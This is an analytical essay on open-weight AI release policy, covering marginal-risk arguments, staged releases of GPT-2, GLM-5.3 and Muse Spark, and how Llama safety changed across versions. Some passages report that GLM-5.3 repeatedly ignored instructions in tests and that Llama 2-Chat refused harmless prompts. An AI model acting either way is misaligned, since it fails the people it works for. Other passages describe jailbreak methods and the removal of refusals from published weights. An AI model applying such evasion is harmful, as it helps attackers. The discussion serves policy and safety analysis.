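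They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because hackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the new ones too, and the team knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because people can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person, amateurs can then use the fine-tuned model, and many such models run on a phone.

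The first verdict dates from February 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. By mid-2026, AISI had found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier, and that safeguards barely hindered the tests. This doesn't prove that the marginal risk is now high, but it does make the 2024 estimate a poor basis for approving a 2026 model. The second verdict is a problem for the argument that the series itself is the iteration. Kapoor and colleagues admit that people will go on misusing the image generators already in circulation even if future ones have robust safeguards, so in this case improving later models does not stop the harm from earlier ones.

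They also say the procedure covers known risks but cannot account for "unknown unknowns", which are a large part of what iterative deployment is meant to catch.

Buytaert turns marginal risk into a rule for governments. Before blocking a release, they should have clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm (mass casualties or something comparable) much easier than existing models and tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. How much blocking would help depends largely on what rival developers publish. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* similarly proposes permitting powerful open models by default and restricting one only if its risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome measure would deal with it.

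This is a high bar, and Buytaert acknowledges the risk, calling irreversibility the strongest argument for restriction. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open model had crossed his threshold, but he thought one eventually would. If he is right, the evidence is needed before that model is released, and a rule that requires clear evidence will tend to take effect too late.

### Monitoring instead of restricting

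The NTIA's 2024 advice aimed to gather evidence in time to act on it. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to conclude that restrictions would never be appropriate. It preferred monitoring, partly because a ban would cut off the evidence that a later decision would need. Its *Recommendations* ask the government to keep a list of specific risks, each with warning signs, a threshold and a set of possible responses, and to consider acting when a sign crosses its threshold.

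Closed models usually acquire an ability before open ones do. Officials can study it in the closed model and decide what to do before an open model catches up. The NTIA calls this interval the "policymaking runway" and expects restrictions to work best before an ability appears in open weights, after which it may be impossible to remove. Defenders of open releases can therefore answer the charge that publishers learn too late, since publishers can learn from somebody else's hosted model. But the safety of the open series then depends on closed developers staying ahead and on someone examining their models.

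AISI's measurements suggest how long officials have to prepare before open models match the hacking abilities of closed ones. In its 2026 tests, the leading open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Testing takes up some of that time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the model's release (CAISI, 2026). If examining a closed model takes about as long, officials have roughly three to six months left, which is probably enough to patch the most important computers but very little time to pass a law.

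The NTIA admitted in 2024 that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. It also warned that the evidence might arise only after somebody had developed or released a dangerous model. In his 2026 essay, Zuckerberg proposes that leading labs give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that it can start securing critical systems earlier. That would give the government more time, but only for models from labs that took part.

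### Who would notice a qualitative change

Zuckerberg said in the 2024 interview that Meta wouldn't publish a model if there were "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible. When Patel asked for an example, Zuckerberg found it hard to give one in the abstract and said the real question was which behaviours Meta would be unable to mitigate. A publisher can mitigate less than a host because other people can undo its mitigations. This condition ought therefore to stop an open release at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, though Zuckerberg didn't draw that conclusion.

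The condition is also hard to reconcile with the argument for small steps. Small steps give warning when abilities grow smoothly, because each model shows a weaker form of what the next one will do. A qualitative change is a jump, so the previous model gives little warning of it, and somebody has to notice it in the new model before publication.

Zuckerberg counted on outsiders' help, giving the many people who study open models as one reason for releasing them. But most outsiders get the weights at the same time as everyone else, so what they discover can stop the next release but not the current one. The same is true of a government assessment that arrives three weeks late. Finding problems before release therefore falls mainly to the developer and any testers it invites. Meta has become more guarded about open releases. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that it would have to be "careful about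 what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). His 2026 essay announces that Meta will resume releasing some open models, and gives its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. This is a real improvement on relying on one man's judgment. On biological and chemical weapons, however, the essay proposes to adjust strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge, and by then the model involved could be on thousands of computers.

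Z.ai is a recent example of a developer that noticed a change in a model's abilities before release and delayed the weights because of it. In August 2026 it announced that its new model, GLM-5.3, had "emergent" hacking abilities. It published the model's scores on two hacking tests, but released the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In September, Anthropic, which sells closed models, argued that the release poses a major risk of cyberattacks, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

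noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes a more worrying detail from the announcement. Z.ai had used the same base model as for GLM-5.2, and every gain came from further training. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June. It isn't clear whether an outsider could have produced the same improvement from them, but even a careful check of GLM-5.2 before its release would have examined a model that didn't yet have these abilities.

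## The case for hosting a model first and publishing its weights later

A developer can run a model on its own servers for weeks or months, watch how people use it, correct what goes wrong, and only then decide whether to publish the weights. Supporters of this staged release agree with critics of open weights that nobody can recall a published model. They conclude that the developer should learn what it can while it can still withdraw the model, and publish the weights afterward.

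During the hosted stage, the developer keeps all five functions of the correction loop. The stage's value depends on how much it reveals about what will happen after publication, and on whether anything the developer learns could change its decision to publish.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

The best-known early example of a staged release varied the size of the model more than the kind of access. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it worried that people would use the model's fluent text for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published the version with 355 million parameters in May, the one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

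OpenAI said in May that before each release step it was considering, among other things, how easily people with different levels of skill could get coherent text from each model size, how much human work the text still needed, how soon someone else would build an equivalent, and what uses people had already found. It monitored online discussion of the model for signs of abuse and gave researchers at four institutions early access to the full version.

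The November report on the release described their findings. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, and text from the three larger versions averaged 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that people could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which the company thought too unreliable to use alone. People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse".

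The credibility scores show how staging can help. Going from 355 million to 774 million parameters added 0.65 points, while the increase to 1.5 billion added only 0.19. By November, the public already had most of what the full model could do on this measure, and OpenAI had reason to think the last step was small.

Publishing smaller versions first also gave outsiders weights to modify, so OpenAI could see what people did with a weaker model before it published a stronger one. But none of the four releases could be reversed. If someone had discovered a serious problem in August, OpenAI could have cancelled the November release, but it couldn't have recalled the weights it published in May.

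OpenAI didn't control the timetable alone, either. In August 2019 two Brown University graduates published their own replica of the full GPT-2 model and estimated that repeating their work would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. OpenAI held back its own copy for another three months, but by then the delay offered little protection.

### Degrees of access

Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, later placed this approach among six levels of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). As access becomes more open, the developer has less control over risk, but more people can audit the system and bring different perspectives to it. The last column of the table adds how each level affects the developer's ability to recall a model.

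| Level of access | What outsiders get | Can the developer end access? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | There is none to end |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over time | Until it publishes weights |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's website or application | Yes |
| Cloud or API | A connection for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | Yes |
| Downloadable | The weights | No |
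| Fully open | The weights and the other components, such as code and data | No |

Casper and colleagues examine three techniques that might offer a middle ground between an API, which the developer can shut down, and downloaded weights, which it can't recall. None of them is an open-weight release, because users can't run the whole model independently, but each could be a stage on the way to one.

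A developer could split a language model, which consists of layers that each pass their results to the next. Users would run most of the layers on their own machines, while the developer would run the rest on a server and could switch them off if something went wrong. But attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers or train a substitute. They do this easily in experiments on small models with small private portions, and nobody yet understands well how the difficulty grows with the size of the model or the share the developer keeps. Splitting also slows the model down, because the two machines have to communicate repeatedly while it writes an answer.

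Hardware locking would tie the model to certified, secure chips, so a copied file would not run elsewhere. It requires specialised equipment that many smaller developers can't afford, and someone would have to maintain the system as models and chips changed.

The most elegant idea uses homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with data it can't read. A developer would publish the model in encrypted form, and only the developer would be able to encrypt inputs for it. Anyone could hold a copy but would need the developer to use it. But existing systems can only handle models with tens of millions of parameters, and GLM-5.3, with 753 billion, is thousands of times larger. Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking and encryption to be useful in niche applications at best.

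For now, developers who want intermediate stages mostly have to rely on selected testers, hosted applications and APIs. They must also decide when to move a model from one stage to the next. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a tiered scheme in which a model's openness depends on demonstrated safety. Under the scheme, a model would be opened only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. The report rejects ideology, precedent and commercial pressure as reasons for opening a model. Developers would build the safeguards. AI safety institutes and other experts would set thresholds and test models against them, and governments would enforce the rules and prepare society.

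The tiered scheme reverses the burden of proof that Buytaert and AI Frontiers prefer. They would let a developer publish unless somebody could show that the risk was too high, whereas the scheme requires somebody to show that it is low enough. Özcan and colleagues wrote that releases come with "no undo button", which is a good reason to require that evidence before release. However, credible evidence is hard to produce for a model that strangers will later modify, and a strict evaluator might never find enough. The scheme would also need wide adoption because, as Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

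### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai tried a short version of staged release in August 2026. It had trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, but the model became better at exploiting them than its designers intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Z.ai admits in its model card that these abilities developed "faster than we expected".

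Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and said it would hold the weights for about two weeks. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that selected partners would get access first and others later. The company would complete its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards before publishing the weights, and would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release before.

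Z.ai gave a reason for the delay, a list of work to finish and an approximate date, but neither the launch coverage nor the model card mentions an assessment result that would have led it to withhold the weights. When Z.ai published them on 28 August, it said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety assessment, 凤凰网 reported, but the model card lists no results from that work. The German trade site KIberblick concluded in *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026) that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved.

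Hosting a model and publishing its weights call for different preparation because some safeguards aren't part of the weights. Z.ai told Reuters that it had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the screening and monitoring, leaving only the trained refusals. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai acknowledged at the launch that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the published model.

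Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The new licence requires companies that sell access to the model and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review by Z.ai before using it commercially. This might make the largest cloud companies more careful, but it won't deter criminals, because the requirement is unlikely to apply to them.

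The delay may have been more useful to defenders. On 14 August, Z.ai also opened a website disclosing more than 2,400 flaws that it said its models had found, and offered to scan open-source projects for others. A maintainer who fixed a flaw that month was safer whatever Z.ai did with the weights. But two weeks is not long to repair widely used software. Anthropic had given defenders much more time with Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to trusted organisations from April. Those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Although Anthropic didn't publish that model's weights, the defenders' head start shrank when GLM-5.3 gave everyone else similar abilities.

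### What evaluators found afterwards

Much of the independent evidence about GLM-5.3 came after its release. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model on 17 September, 20 days later, as Fasano and colleagues note in their own report of 29 September. They found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks on its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but the same techniques didn't work on Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the weak safeguards significantly increased the abilities available to malicious hackers, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too.

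Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants customers to value its controls, so its verdict on the safeguards should be treated with some caution. The finding about the model's abilities has better support. In its own evaluation, published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular found that the model could complete three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the strongest result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported.

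The weakness of the safeguards matters most for judging the delay. Anthropic's team tried the same techniques on its own hosted models, so those techniques probably didn't require the weights. If so, testers could have found this weakness while GLM-5.3 was only on Z.ai's servers, and perhaps they did. Z.ai could have withheld the weights while it tried to fix the problem. After 28 August, it could improve only the copies it ran itself and any later version.

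People later removed the refusals altogether. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026) reported that unrestricted versions were circulating online by 30 September.

### Muse Spark and the six-month wait

Meta took longer. It began hosting Muse Spark in April 2026 and at first declined to publish the weights. In July 2025, Zuckerberg had written that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. He was giving a reason for caution about powerful models in general, rather than describing a problem with Muse Spark that Meta could fix before publication. By August 2026 he was more worried about leading labs keeping powerful models for themselves, and he promised that Meta would open some models again.

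Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of weights on 15 October. Meta said it was publishing them partly so that people would be free to run advanced models wherever they like, including at home, and that open releases help safety research across the field. It had given the model additional safety training because the weights would be public. Meta also evaluated the model against its own framework for the most severe risks and reported that it "met the thresholds our framework requires for release".

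Meta's approach this time is closer to what Özcan and colleagues want than its earlier practice. In 2025 they complained that Meta had published its most advanced series of open models without any public assessment against its own safety framework. This time Meta applied thresholds and put detailed results in a model card. But it was still judging its own model, and it released the weights before the full evaluation report, which it promised "soon". An outsider who found a mistake in that report would be too late to stop the release.

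It's also unclear how much the six months of hosting contributed. The announcement doesn't mention the earlier refusal or anything Meta learned from users in the meantime. Meta had hosted at least three versions by then (Muse Spark, 1.1 and 1.2), and the open model had extra training of its own, so Meta hadn't spent six months observing the exact model it published. Experience with the hosted versions may well have helped Meta improve the open one, though.

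### What people do once they can modify the weights

A host can learn from ordinary use which requests get past the safeguards, where the model gives bad advice, and which unexpected uses become popular. These lessons still apply when people run the published model unchanged, as many will.

The host learns much less about people who will modify the model, because a hosted service gives them little chance to do so. CAISI tested how well GLM-5.2 resisted prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, but added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent those safeguards however robust they are. A model could therefore do very well while hosted and behave quite differently a week after its weights are published.

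Well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard evaluations often miss the damage. A developer that offers only a chat application won't discover it either.

A developer could discover some of the misuse by offering fine-tuning on its own servers before publishing the weights, as Casper and colleagues suggest. Normally a host tries to block harmful training data, and malicious customers try to disguise it. A developer that wants a realistic preview of misuse would typically not restrict the data. Those customers would then have little reason to hide what they were doing, and the developer could learn from them.

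Offering hosted fine-tuning before publishing the weights is a clever way to study misuse, but it depends on malicious people using the service. Someone planning a serious crime has good reason to avoid the developer's computers, especially if the developer has announced that it will publish the weights in two weeks, because they can wait and then work unobserved. Hosted fine-tuning is therefore likely to reveal more about careless users and impatient malicious ones than about patient malicious ones, who may matter most. The developer can also test the model as an attacker would, but its testers would need to anticipate what outsiders will try.

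A developer could instead do what OpenAI did with GPT-2 and publish a smaller version first. This would expose a weaker model to real modification while the stronger one stayed on the host's servers. Z.ai published a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, on 27 August, only a day before the full model, which left no time to learn from it. Flash was also not clearly weak enough to be a safe trial. Le Fil IA reports Anthropic's finding that it assembled a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40, at Z.ai's prices. The trial version has to be similar enough to the full model for the lessons to apply, but weak enough to do little harm if publishing it turns out to be a mistake. GPT-2's smaller versions probably met both conditions, but they will be harder to meet with models that can already do serious damage.

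### When a delay can change the decision

Hosting a model first works as a test only if some results would lead the developer to withhold the weights. Otherwise, the delay may still give the developer time to fix some faults or help other people prepare, as Z.ai did by reporting software flaws, but it can't improve the decision about whether to publish. To show that it might withhold the weights, the developer should decide in advance which results would prevent publication, who will judge them, and what it will do if they are bad.

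The examples differ in whether the developer had a rule for stopping a release. For GPT-2, OpenAI listed the factors it was considering but didn't say how much evidence of misuse would stop it from releasing the next larger version. Z.ai announced roughly when it would publish. Meta had thresholds but applied them itself. When Altman postponed gpt-oss for the second time in 2025, he said he didn't know how long the tests would take. That wasn't a stopping rule either, but at least the release date depended on the tests.

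An announced date creates pressure to meet it. On 17 August, three days into the hosted stage of GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.ai had not yet released the weights, so it could still have acted on the warning. It published them 11 days later, as planned. Z.ai may have had good reasons to discount the opinion of a competitor whose own agents had broken into Hugging Face. But it published no rule for when it would delay a release, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence would have persuaded it to wait.

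Two weeks was also too short for a thorough outside check. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 20 days after the weights came out. If the agency had started on 14 August and taken equally long, it would have finished on 3 September, six days after publication. A Chinese company might not want an American agency to decide when it can release a model, but other evaluators need time too. A rule could leave the release date open until someone had completed an independent assessment.

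The rule would be more useful if it measured what the model can do without its safeguards, and whether defenders are ready for it, rather than only how often the model refuses dangerous requests. Refusals are easy to test, but people can remove them. In July 2026, US and UK government institutes tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench. It never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, whereas the most capable closed models averaged 20 such successes with their safeguards off. A developer could agree that if a model exceeded a set number of these successes, it would stay hosted until maintainers had patched the flaws it found in important software. Those patches would still protect people after someone removed the model's refusals.

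Such a rule might keep a model on its host's servers for a long time, and delay has drawbacks. KIberblick mentions an open-source maintainer whose commercial model refused to analyse a vulnerability in the maintainer's own software. Maintainers in that position have to wait for a model they can run without a provider's restrictions. University researchers and small companies may also struggle to pay to host their own models for a long time before release. Another developer may publish a similar model in the meantime, as the Brown graduates did in 2019. AISI found that leading open models are only months behind closed ones in hacking. This short lead gives a developer a reason to use the time it has, but also limits what it can achieve by holding back alone.

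### The last step

Staged release is fully iterative deployment while the model stays on its developer's servers. Publishing the weights is a separate decision. The hosted stage can inform that decision and make a mistake less likely, but it doesn't make a mistake easier to reverse. Even after six months of corrections, a developer can lose the ability to repair the model within minutes of publication, once the first copies have been downloaded.

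Publication also exposes the model to techniques that didn't exist during the hosted stage. If other people learn to improve the published weights as much as Z.ai improved GLM-5.2, the developer can't go back and run another hosted stage that includes those improvements.

On the day Meta opened Muse Spark, seven other companies offered access to the model and four services offered its weights for download. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 lists more than 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 versions that other people compressed to run on smaller machines. If Z.ai came to agree with Anthropic about the safeguards, it could act on that in its next model, but it could not change any of those copies.

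## What each Llama release changed because of the one before

Defenders of open release argue that it is enough to correct later models. If they are right, the Llama series ought to show Meta doing so. Some changes between releases look like corrections. Others came from competition or from developers who wanted new features, and a change that followed a problem wasn't necessarily a response to it. The evidence of correction is most convincing where Meta described a fault in one model and then reduced it in the next.

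### Galactica's demo and its weights

Meta learned its first lesson from Galactica, a model it released in November 2022, three months before LLaMA. Meta had trained it on 106 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of scientific text, and hoped it would help researchers summarise papers and solve mathematical problems. The company released versions with 125 million to 120 billion parameters and put a public demo online. People soon found that Galactica produced plausible scientific nonsense, some of it offensive, and Meta took the demo down after three days.

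Meta paused the Galactica demo but kept the models available to researchers, according to the team's statement in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022). Later that month, Snoswell and Burgess (2022) noted in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that anyone could still use the model's code. The weights are also on Hugging Face, where the page for the largest version, Meta's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, showed 701 downloads in a month in mid-2026, more than three years after Meta paused the demo.

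Willison (2023) quotes Ross Taylor, one of Galactica's developers, explaining what went wrong. Taylor said the team of eight was overstretched and released the demo "without checks". The team wanted to find out what scientists would ask, partly because those questions would be useful for further training, but journalists asked Galactica about things outside its field.

A year later, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat that Meta had probably misjudged people's expectations and had applied the lessons to its next models. Her example was publishing a guide to responsible use along with a model. LeCun gave another when asked why researchers had to fill in a form to get LLaMA. He replied that the last time Meta made a language model available to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face". Both lessons concern how to manage a release, and LeCun's sounds more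 like a complaint about the critics than an admission that they had a point, but Galactica did change how Meta released LLaMA.

### LLaMA and the leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. *LLaMA* (2023) expressed the hope that the release would help make language models more robust and less toxic and biased. LLaMA was a base model, without the further training that teaches an assistant to refuse dangerous requests, so the main safeguard was control over who could have the weights. Meta would consider each application separately and allow only noncommercial research, to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse" (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023).

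That control lasted about a week. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that on 3 March somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the model over BitTorrent. *Runaway LLaMA* reported that users also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and that Meta filed takedown requests. But those requests couldn't remove the torrents. CyberScoop found several, and somebody had asked Meta to add a torrent link to its own GitHub page. A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that the release strategy still balanced "responsibility and openness". Fortune (2023) reported that the company would not give up open research.

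In June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. They complained that LLaMA would write a letter in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, a request that ChatGPT refused. They asked whether Meta had assessed the risk of a leak, what takedown notices it had sent, and whether it had considered offering the model through an API instead. They also asked what Meta had learned and what it had changed as a result.

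The senators' letter was a good opportunity for Meta to explain how it was correcting its approach. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment but told employees that Meta remained committed to "an open science-based approach to AI research". The senators asked for answers by 15 June, and Meta doesn't appear to have published any.

Some experts thought there was little to correct. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI Lab, told VentureBeat that he didn't consider the release an unacceptable risk, because the largest closed models were more capable. He added that language models would have spread much the same if Meta had never released LLaMA, since an institute in the United Arab Emirates had published a better one, Falcon.

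### Llama 2 and its refusals

Llama 2 came out on 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Meta no longer judged each application. People filled in a short form and received a download link by email, and Open Future's *The Mirage of Open-Source AI* said it was unclear whether anyone checked the forms. The licence allowed most commercial use, but it excluded companies with more than 700 million users and banned using Llama 2 to improve other language models. Users also had to accept a list of prohibited uses. Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023) pointed out that Meta would struggle to enforce the list once people had the code.

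After a leak, Meta relaxed the control that had failed. It may have concluded that an approval process isn't worth the trouble if it fails within a week, but that is a guess. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, declined to say what role the leak had played. Fortune (2024) reports that Meta's leaders were deadlocked over releasing the model openly, partly because two earlier open releases had "backfired badly". Zuckerberg heard from people on all sides and then, according to LeCun, decided to go ahead.

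Meta did more to make Llama 2 itself safe. It published a base model and Llama 2-Chat, a version trained further for conversation. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the safety training. Annotators wrote prompts that might provoke harmful answers, along with safe answers to them, and the team trained the model on those examples. Annotators then compared several of the model's answers to a prompt and chose the safest. The team used these choices to train a second model that scores answers for safety, then trained Llama 2-Chat to get higher scores.

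More than 350 people helped attack successive versions of Llama 2 before its release. At first, a tester working on the 7-billion-parameter model could get harmful answers with 1.8 prompts an hour, and after several rounds this fell to 0.45. On average, each new version resisted about 90% of the prompts that had worked in the previous round. Meta also trained a 34-billion-parameter version but held it back because there hadn't been enough time to attack it properly.

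This was a correction loop, but it ran inside Meta before anyone downloaded the model. Touvron and colleagues explain that studying how people use a model after the fact isn't enough to find its risks. They say that closed products such as ChatGPT owed much of their usability and safety to this kind of safety training, and that the open models of the time lacked it. They don't present the training as a response to LLaMA's leak, and competition could explain the change equally well.

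The base model became less safe by at least one measure. On ToxiGen, which measures how often a model produces toxic text about particular groups, the score rose from 21.77% for the largest LLaMA to 24.60% for the largest Llama 2. Meta had chosen not to filter the training data aggressively, partly to make the model more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech. The corresponding chat model, which had safety training, scored 0.01%, but Meta published both, so people could choose the one without that training.

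Llama 2-Chat had the opposite problem. It sometimes refused harmless requests because they contained a word like "bomb". Touvron and colleagues found that it did this on about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but much more often on 210 borderline prompts they had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". They admitted that their safety training sometimes "goes too far", and promised to release updated versions.

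### Llama 3 and the filters

In April 2024, nine months after Llama 2, Meta released Llama 3 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Meta said it had aimed to address developers' feedback and make the models more helpful, and that it had substantially reduced false refusals.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers the updated versions Meta released in July, describes how the developers tried to make the model safe without making it refuse harmless requests. They collected dangerous prompts and harmless ones that closely resembled them, such as a question about how to "steal the spotlight" from a best friend, and trained the model to answer the harmless ones helpfully. They then adjusted the mix while measuring how often the model broke the safety rules and how often it refused a harmless request. They needed both measures because a model that refuses everything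 never breaks the rules. Their tests contained more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability.

Independent research supports Meta's account. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested whether models refuse harmless tasks when a prompt asks them to take on the persona of someone from a particular social group. False refusals fell substantially between the earlier and later Llama models. Newer models don't always improve in this way. Google's early Gemma models rarely refused, but a 9-billion-parameter second-generation model refused 13.18% of the time when asked to judge whether a text was offensive. Meta's deliberate work on the problem therefore probably explains some of Llama's improvement.

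The reduction in refusals is the clearest case of Meta learning from one Llama and correcting the next. Meta measured the fault, published it and reduced it, and outsiders could confirm the improvement. However, making the model comply more often mainly improved the product, although it may also have given users less reason to strip out the safety training.

Llama Guard is more clearly a safety measure. It is a separate model that reads a user's prompt, the main model's answer, or both, and classifies them as safe or unsafe. Developers who build applications on Llama can use it to block harmful material. Meta published the first version in 2023. Llama Guard 2 came with Llama 3 and adopted a standard list of hazards from the industry group MLCommons. Llama Guard 3 followed in July 2024 and added support for more languages and for models that search the web or run code. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026)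 reports that Llama Guard 4 can also check images.

Filters like Llama Guard 3 reduce violations, but they bring back some of the refusals that Meta had worked to remove. When Meta used Llama Guard 3 to check both prompts and answers in English, violations by its largest model fell by 86%, but false refusals rose by 102%. Developers can limit the false refusals by turning the filter on only for certain harms. But the filter doesn't stop people from misusing their own copy of the model, because they can run the model without it.

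### Llama 3.1 405B

Goldman (2024), in *As Meta debuts its Llama 3 model*, reported that Meta said in April it would decide whether and how to release its largest Llama 3 model after safety testing. Fortune corrected an earlier version of the article, which said Meta had already decided. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. The weights reportedly leaked shortly beforehand, but this time a leak mattered less because Meta was about to release them publicly.

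Meta (2024) asked people only to share their contact details and accept a licence. Unlike the Llama 2 licence, the Llama 3.1 licence let them use the model's output to improve other models. Joe Spisak, who led product management for Llama, said in Sequoia Capital's *Meta’s Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B* that his team had met Zuckerberg many times about this change, and that the aim was "maximal adoption". When his interviewers asked about the main argument against open release, he mentioned competitors. People at Meta may still have raised safety, since the company tested the model for dangerous abilities before release. Its uplift studies found that the model gave attackers no significant help.

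Meta made at least two safety changes that it could trace to known weaknesses. One was to collect safety data for each new language. Meta had tested Llama 2 only in English, and when it added other languages, it found that safety training in English didn't readily carry over to them.

The other change came from outside research on many-shot jailbreaking, published earlier in 2024. In this attack, a long prompt can contain hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and the model may continue the pattern. Llama 3.1 would have been much more exposed than the April models because it could read prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, while their limit was about 8,000. Meta therefore trained it to behave safely even after reading such examples. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that this training largely neutralised attacks with as many as 256 examples and had little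 or no effect on false refusals.

Other weaknesses remained. In 2023, testers got harmful material from early versions of Llama 2 by asking for a story or a poem, and Meta said later versions had improved. A year later, testers could still get harmful answers from Llama 3 models by presenting a request as hypothetical, asking the model to play a character, or escalating gradually over a conversation. In both years, long conversations worked better than single prompts. The problem persisted through two rounds of training, but Meta may still have made progress, since the testers may also have become more skilled.

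The larger model also did worse than the smaller one in some ways. In a test of whether a model would run malicious code, the 405-billion-parameter model complied with 10.4% of prompts and the 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8%. Meta also observed that its larger models wrote more insecure code. It knew about both problems when it published the weights, and it offered a filter called Code Shield to catch insecure code.

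### How large the steps were

One rough measure of the step between releases is the amount of computation used in training. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the total is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Two of the six operations go into predicting the next token, and four go into working out how to adjust the parameters.

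| Largest model in the release | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | February 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 1.5 times |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 7.5 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 6 times |

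Meta increased training compute about 69-fold in 17 months, in one small step followed by two large ones. The two large steps together multiplied compute by 45 in one year. Three equal steps would have been about fourfold each.

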